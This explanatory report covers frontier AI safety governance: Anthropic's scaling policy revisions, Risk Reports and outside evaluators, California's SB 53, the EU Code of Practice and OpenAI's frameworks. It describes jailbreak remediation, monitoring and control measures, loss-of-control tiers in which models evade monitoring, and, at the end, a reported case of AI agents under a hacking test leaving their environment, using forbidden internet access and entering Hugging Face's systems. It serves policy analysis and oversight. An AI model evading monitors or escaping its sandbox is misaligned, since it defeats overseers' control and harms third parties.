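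The security half of the plan has 17 controls, many of which Anthropic already had in place. Nobody would have standing, high-privilege access to the model weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and their access would expire. Company computers would run only approved software, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights as bait, with an alarm if anyone accessed them. Honest employees would have no reason to do so, so false alarms would be unlikely.

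An auditor could check most of these controls fairly easily, for instance by listing everyone with permanent access to the weights. The deployment layers are harder to check because the plan has no error rates for the classifiers and no deadline for a patch. SaferAI found the same contrast across the industry.

### What was running in May 2025

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. It had built classifiers for both inputs and outputs to meet the deployment standard, and it credits the policy with pushing it to do so. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the protections as:

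- classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content
- access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers
- red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, to keep track of jailbreaks
- "a number of noteworthy security controls"

This matches the plan fairly well, although the summary omits the slower monitoring layer and the time engineers take to fix a jailbreak. Anthropic judged that it had met the standard at reasonable cost, and noted that some other companies had since built similar classifiers for biological weapons. This is the company's own assessment, but Anthropic did build the classifiers to satisfy a written rule, and few other published commitments are so clearly linked to a piece of engineering.

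The table below traces one requirement, rapid remediation, from the policy towards the people who carry it out. "Blank" means that neither version 2.2 nor the October 2024 plan gives the answer.

| Part of the policy sentence | Control | Owner | Evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks "will be identified" | Slower classifiers that review answers afterwards; the bug bounty | Blank | Monitoring results, compared with evidence chosen in advance (figures blank) | Blank |
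| "and remediated" | Retrained classifiers; a changed prompt until the patch is ready; human reviewers for unclear cases | Blank | Tests of the classifiers against the new jailbreak (passing level blank) | Blank |
| "promptly enough" to stop attackers gaining much | Restricted access in an emergency | Blank for the incident; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Safeguards Report | The Safeguards Report; rehearsals of the incident procedure | Blank (no time limit, no number of jailbreaks) |

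Anthropic had a reason for leaving the last column open. It explains in a footnote to version 2.2 that a principled pass mark for red-teaming depends on other factors, such as how good the monitoring is and how quickly staff can respond to a jailbreak. This is sound, because ten jailbreaks that each last an hour give attackers ten hours with an unguarded model, while one that lasts a week gives them 168. But someone still has to choose the acceptable combination, and the on-call engineer needs to know what it is. There is no similar reason for leaving the owner column empty.

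### The rules Anthropic broke

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance. Anthropic disclosed four departures from the letter of the rules:

- The most recent evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. Testers had used the extra time to draw more out of the models.
- Testers had swapped the autonomy tasks named in the policy for others that Anthropic considered stronger. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text as well.
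- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to show its full ability. Examples are letting it reason step by step and having it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- The evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the six-fold scaling buffer, a safety margin that the policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

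Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques look like the most serious of them because weak elicitation can hide a dangerous ability, as Collman and colleagues warned, while a late test still gives the right result. Anthropic disclosed the gaps in its internal Capability Report and considered a large underestimate unlikely.

Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. It changed the rule in three of the four cases. It extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. It dropped the six-fold buffer because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence, and it clarified the wording on autonomy tasks. In the fourth case, the missing techniques, it changed its practice and began to keep a systematic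 record of gaps.

Each change is reasonable on its own, and the buffer was probably impossible to comply with honestly. But Anthropic could report being three days late only because the policy set a deadline. If the rule had been to test "regularly", Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose. As of May 2026, Anthropic's updates page has no later list of this kind, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether compliance improved or the looser rules became harder to break.

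### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Its one substantive change was to a footnote about employees who might steal the model weights. The security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new footnote excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

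"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has none. Anthropic therefore no longer promised, as part of ASL-3, to protect the weights from the employees who could most easily take them.

Anthropic's explanation in the changelog is that ASL-3 is meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees could steal a model anyway. For models that automate AI research, the main worry is sabotage by the model, which doesn't require theft. The weak point in this reasoning is that a thief could post the weights online, so one dishonest employee could give everyone an unguarded model.

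The change relaxed the standard the controls had to meet, without switching any of them off. A security engineer preparing the Safeguards Report no longer had to argue that the controls would stop a colleague with access to the weights. The October 2024 plan included temporary access, approval by a colleague, an insider threat programme and simulated insider attacks, and Anthropic promised to keep improving these protections. Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but the timing made it look worse, because it came shortly before the company declared that it had met the standard.

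### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced most of this structure. Anthropic had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The threshold for automating research was also hard to assess. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

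Anthropic had also never fully defined ASL-4, one of its higher safety levels, and now doubted that a company could meet such a standard alone. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

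The main argument in version 3.4 is that the total risk depends on every competing developer. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research.

Anthropic therefore split its commitments in two. It will keep some whatever its rivals do, including the existing ASL-3 protections. The stricter ones became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It also promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals against which it grades its own progress. A few commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.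 If a rival has a much better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

Among the responses, the fullest outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They are mainly concerned that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a costly and therefore believable warning to others. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would not have the same effect.

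Williams and Freund also found weaker commitments on future security. Protection against theft by states now appears only among the industry recommendations. Anthropic has dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, along with the promise to write a case explaining how it had made the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

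Even so, Williams and Freund came to support the rewrite on balance. A footnote in the old pledge had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. And the old thresholds gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one, since doing so could trigger enormous costs. They prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. They add that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. Neither would have required a rival's cooperation or a scientific advance, so competition does not explain their absence very well.

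The roadmap goals are less binding than the old rules but often more specific. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the test of success was a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. A deployment team could work from a goal this specific. But Anthropic set the goal, wrote the report and judged the result, and missing it would have had no formal consequence.

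### Risk Reports

In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are with their safeguards in place and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal models that pose significantly more risk from sabotage or automated research than earlier reports described. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must describe conditions on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

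The procedure has these steps:

1. Subject experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Usually, trusted outsiders comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
4. They promptly send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the trust.
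5. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are as dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

The fifth step is a useful check on the excuse a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. The fourth is weaker than the rule in version 2.2, because the board and the trust now hear of a decision promptly after its approval rather than before the company goes ahead.

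Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to launches, so they do not work as a release gate. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it must do so within 30 days of recognising this, so staff may use the model for a month before any public analysis appears. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment, so some kind of internal gate exists.

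That report also shows how far the format has moved towards a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. A reviewer can dispute one claim and work out which conclusions depend on it, which is hard to do with a general assurance that safeguards are adequate. An appendix describes how internal use is monitored and the measures that can block a model's actions, such as sandboxes, code review and classifiers.

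Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. They receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were justified. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review itself. But version 3.4, of July 2026, requires Anthropic to share the unredacted report with only 200 employees, whereas it used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

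### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the handling of complaints

Most of the remaining decisions come to one person. Version 3.4 gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving development and deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
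- receiving and dealing with reports of noncompliance
- deciding how to interpret the policy where it is unclear

An engineer who does not know whether a rule applies can at least find out whom to ask, and most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study offered less than that. The drawback is that this concentrates power in the officer, who can help write a rule, decide what it means, approve a release under it, and then receive the complaint that the release broke it.

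Anthropic's complaints process partly addresses this. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, and can choose a recipient other than the officer, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must reach a member of the board. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, protect the person who complained and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which probably suits an engineer with a doubt better than a formal accusation.

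Outsiders learn less about noncompliance under version 3.4 than under version 2.2. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was to periodically release information about internal reports of noncompliance. Under version 3.4, it must notify the board of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. Risk Reports must still cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in earlier reports, so some breaches should become public that way.

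About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess outcomes, so they can check that the right people signed a Risk Report on time but not whether the decision to sign was sound.

### METR's staff inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, which went beyond the policy's minimum. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

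The six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact sensitive information. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

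Earlier reviews had worked differently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The deeper access came with heavy redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let the evaluators state their overall conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers now have a second opinion from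 people who have seen the evidence, but they still cannot check the reasoning themselves.

The arrangement has already produced an important disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can publish such a view, but under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement.

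### The threshold and the pause of November 2026

The threshold has been difficult to define. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has met it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic has also met it if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a nine-fold combined gain. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the speed would produce an 81-fold gain in one year.

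Version 2.2 estimated the actual baseline at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.4 has no such figure. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, since one is about the company's progress and the other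 is about a single model.

Compulsory outside review, though, depends on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this same threshold. If the company has crossed it but no released model has, it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet. METR's involvement makes the question less urgent, but a procedure should settle it, and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the interpretation.

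Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this threshold make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not cause much more harm. The necessary restrictions would also apply to the chief executive. This is far stricter than the ASL-3 standard after the May 2025 footnote, but it is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan at this level is to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

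Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent voluntary steps over time. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

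The pause counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never hold back a model once it had dropped its pledge. It does less to address the complaint about weaker commitments, because a company can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one. Under version 2.2, a withdrawn model could return once it met the ASL-3 deployment standard. Version 3.4 has no equivalent condition for ending a voluntary pause, so a team with a finished model has no published test it could pass to get the model released.

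## California, the EU and OpenAI's compliance framework

Anthropic's pause was voluntary, as were most of the commitments it rewrote in 2026, but lawmakers have since made part of this work compulsory. California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a Code of Practice describes one way to do so. In May 2026 OpenAI published a single document for both, the Frontier Governance Framework, which lets readers compare the lawmakers' demands with one company's response.

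### What California requires

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

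SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and the risks of models used inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must explain how it defines its thresholds but may set them at any level. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

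With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework.

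Legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising its revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a breach of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

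This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator or an on-call security engineer would probably qualify. A product manager who saw a colleague skip a test might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Procedures that name the people responsible for each check would also make it clearer whom the act protects.

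### What the EU Code adds

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have obligations for such models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice.

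The chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. A company that signs the Code has to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that attackers get around. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

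The company must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the regulator can examine the evidence behind a score.

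Much of this detail never reaches the public. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles. It presumes that a company has met this requirement if it assigns them as follows:

- oversight, to a board committee or another suitable independent body
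- ownership, to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product, who then assign parts of it to operational managers
- support and monitoring, to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development
- assurance, to someone such as a head of internal audit, who advises the board on whether the whole system is adequate

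Under this arrangement, the head of product shares responsibility for risk, and the executive who monitors that risk has no launch deadline to meet. The Code also calls for the company's leaders to check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It does not specify which of them may stop a release. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, cautions that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibility.

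### When a company must report an incident

Both texts give deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but they cover different events.

| Event | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it amounts to a catastrophe or otherwise fits the definition | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 15 days, if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | 5 days |
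| A death | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, tampering with or theft of weights, or a catastrophe | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days, if it fits the definition | 15 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days | No separate deadline |
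| An incident that fits California's definition and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In the EU, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

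If a company that has signed the Code discovers on a Monday that a model's weights were stolen that day, it must send its first report to the AI Office by Saturday. If nobody is hurt, it may not have to report the theft to California, because SB 53 covers weight theft only if it leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. The on-call engineer therefore needs a procedure that covers both definitions and a record of when someone at the company first learned of the theft.

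Definitions like these can take years to settle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, draws a comparison with a 2022 US act on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed the act, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Neither California nor the EU sets a time limit for containing an incident, so a team could meet every reporting deadline without having decided whether to switch the model off.

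### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It said that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is OpenAI's official framework for California and, for the EU, the public summary of a fuller one.

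The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage is close to California's, but California counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

OpenAI defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model helps as much as public resources do, or materially assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful vulnerabilities. A Tier 3 model can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness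 Framework.

The loss-of-control tiers describe how well a model works by itself and hides what it is doing. At Tier 2, it can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect an escape from human control or rule one out. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

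In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The subject returned in the Frontier Governance Framework because the EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code also requires measurable tiers for each of the four, but OpenAI's public text has none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than tests beforehand. The version of the framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

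As in the Preparedness Framework, none of the published tiers includes a test score. OpenAI mentions the "cannot rule out" approach to borderline results only as an example of past caution and does not promise to use it again.

### Who recommends, decides and oversees

The Frontier Governance Framework mostly refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the release decision. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can then recommend deployment, request more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group to "strive" for recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. All recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

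Under the new framework, OpenAI must also document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which they would stop being acceptable. The EU Code requires the same statement. This record could be very useful to the people who run a model after launch, because each condition can become a trigger in their runbook. For instance, if a justification assumed that investigators would review suspicious accounts within a day, a three-day backlog would reopen the decision.

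The chapter on responsibility, about a page long, mostly assigns duties to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The public text covers the oversight role in the EU Code, but it doesn't identify the executives who own each risk, the separate executive who monitors them, or the person who provides assurance. It does mention continuing legal and compliance reviews, and the unredacted version may also be more complete here. The text is more specific about who may propose changes to the framework. It lists five job titles, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, along with the advisory group and executive leadership,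 and puts the legal department in charge of the process. It lists no job titles for the people who run the tests or respond to incidents.

### The incident response plan

OpenAI keeps a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the Frontier Governance Framework summarises in about two pages. A second plan covers cybersecurity incidents. The table shows which details OpenAI has published and which an on-call engineer would have to find in the internal plan.

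| Stage | Fixed in the public text | Left to internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press or reviews of activity on and off the platform | Which signals need a response, and from whom |
| Triage | Staff assess whether the event is a safety incident, determine its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams" | The severity levels, the teams and the time allowed |
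| Investigation and containment | Response teams find the cause, scope and impact, and act to contain the incident "if necessary" | Who may stop a model or training run, how quickly, and what to do if they are unsure |
| Follow-up | OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective "if needed" | Who decides that one is needed, and who checks the fixes |
| External reporting | OpenAI determines whether the law requires a report and sends it within the deadline | Who makes that determination, and how staff record when the clock started |

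The public summary lists the stages in a sensible order, but a team could not complete them strictly one at a time. OpenAI plans to use information from its investigation and repairs in its reports to the authorities. An EU report on damage to critical infrastructure is due within two days, when the investigation may hardly have begun. The team has to prepare that report while still containing the incident, and the Code lets companies record what they don't yet know.

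Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the list of alarms, but not the severity scale or the maximum response times. OpenAI has already published one response time, the 30-minute limit on disproving a critical alarm.

### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before release. SB 53 requires their frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI applies its framework to models available outside the company. It also applies it to internal models "in some cases", but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

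California's text gives circumvention as one example of an internal risk. Circumvention is the only internal risk in OpenAI's statement of scope, which limits it further with the phrase "in some cases". An employee who used an unreleased model to help make a weapon would create a catastrophic risk from internal use, but on a plain reading, OpenAI's statement does not cover this case.

The Preparedness Framework goes further by covering significant AI agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. An engineer working on such an agent therefore has to follow the company's own policy as well as the document written for regulators.

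Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets, and are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers don't have to publish the transparency report until outsiders get access to the model. The EU Code requires lighter tests throughout development, but the full assessment and the report to the AI Office can wait until the model is about to go on the market.

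### Federal and British commitments

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to set up controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who oversee them enough authority. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to have an independent board committee review progress reports on the controls.

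A board committee that reads regular reports resembles the oversight role in the EU Code, and it could let an evaluation team bypass executives who are in a hurry. But the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding". The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 plan concerns technical best practice, and the institute has no regulation of its own to enforce.

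### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety rules, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The changes xAI and Google DeepMind made to their rules in 2025 are consistent with that incentive.

OpenAI's two documents are further evidence, though they don't prove a motive. The Preparedness Framework describes types of tests, examples of safeguards and the advisory group's options. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated as its legal framework in California, is less detailed on all three and narrower on internal use. OpenAI says it has two documents because they serve different purposes, which is plausible, since a company should be free to experiment with practices that go beyond the law. Even so, OpenAI may be able to break a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework without incurring the penalty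 for departing from its legal framework. The attorney general could argue otherwise, at least about release decisions, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for those. A misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document.

The penalty is probably too small to explain much caution. Private lawsuits may worry companies more. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident that relies on California's computer fraud law as well as SB 53. In such a case, a detailed public promise that the company had broken would help the plaintiffs.

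Liability encourages companies to write precise procedures when lawmakers specify the details themselves. A company cannot reliably meet a two-day deadline unless somebody is assigned to decide what is reportable, including at weekends. The EU Code also requires signatories to keep track of their processes and key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so the regulator can compare the procedure with what staff did. Companies still have good reason to keep their published promises general, but their internal procedures have probably become more precise, although only the AI Office, and not the public, can check this.

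California has not yet decided how detailed companies' frameworks should be. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues list this level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Others include which companies to cover and how to sort incident information. They describe SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government the means to verify their claims. Acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

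The danger of acting too early applies mainly to test methods and passing scores. California could require every framework to identify who may halt a release and how soon staff must respond to an alarm, without specifying how to test for biological weapons skills. Auditors also need such details, because they cannot check whether a company notified "appropriate" teams without knowing which teams those were.

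In November 2026 the state proposed to go further. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, makes the same case for federal law, arguing that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. If the state wrote the baseline, a company could no longer reduce its legal exposure on the points it covered by writing a vaguer framework.

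Existing laws on audits are weaker than these recommendations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and that AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. New bills usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date or the state finds another route.

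The November recommendations would also require companies to have independently verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. To comply at any hour, a company would need an on-call employee with the authority and technical access to switch off a model that customers were using.

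## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the decision not to stop

On 27 June 2026, a security tool raised an alert about one of OpenAI's tests. On-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, AI agents under test left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report and a shorter account. Outsiders can learn much of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided from these documents.

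The agents ran on two models, mainly an experimental one that OpenAI used for internal research and did not intend to release. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

### Who knew what, and when

The table follows the events as OpenAI describes them in the technical report. "Not published" means neither of the company's accounts gives the answer.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | Who could stop the test | Where the information went |
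|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not published | Not published |
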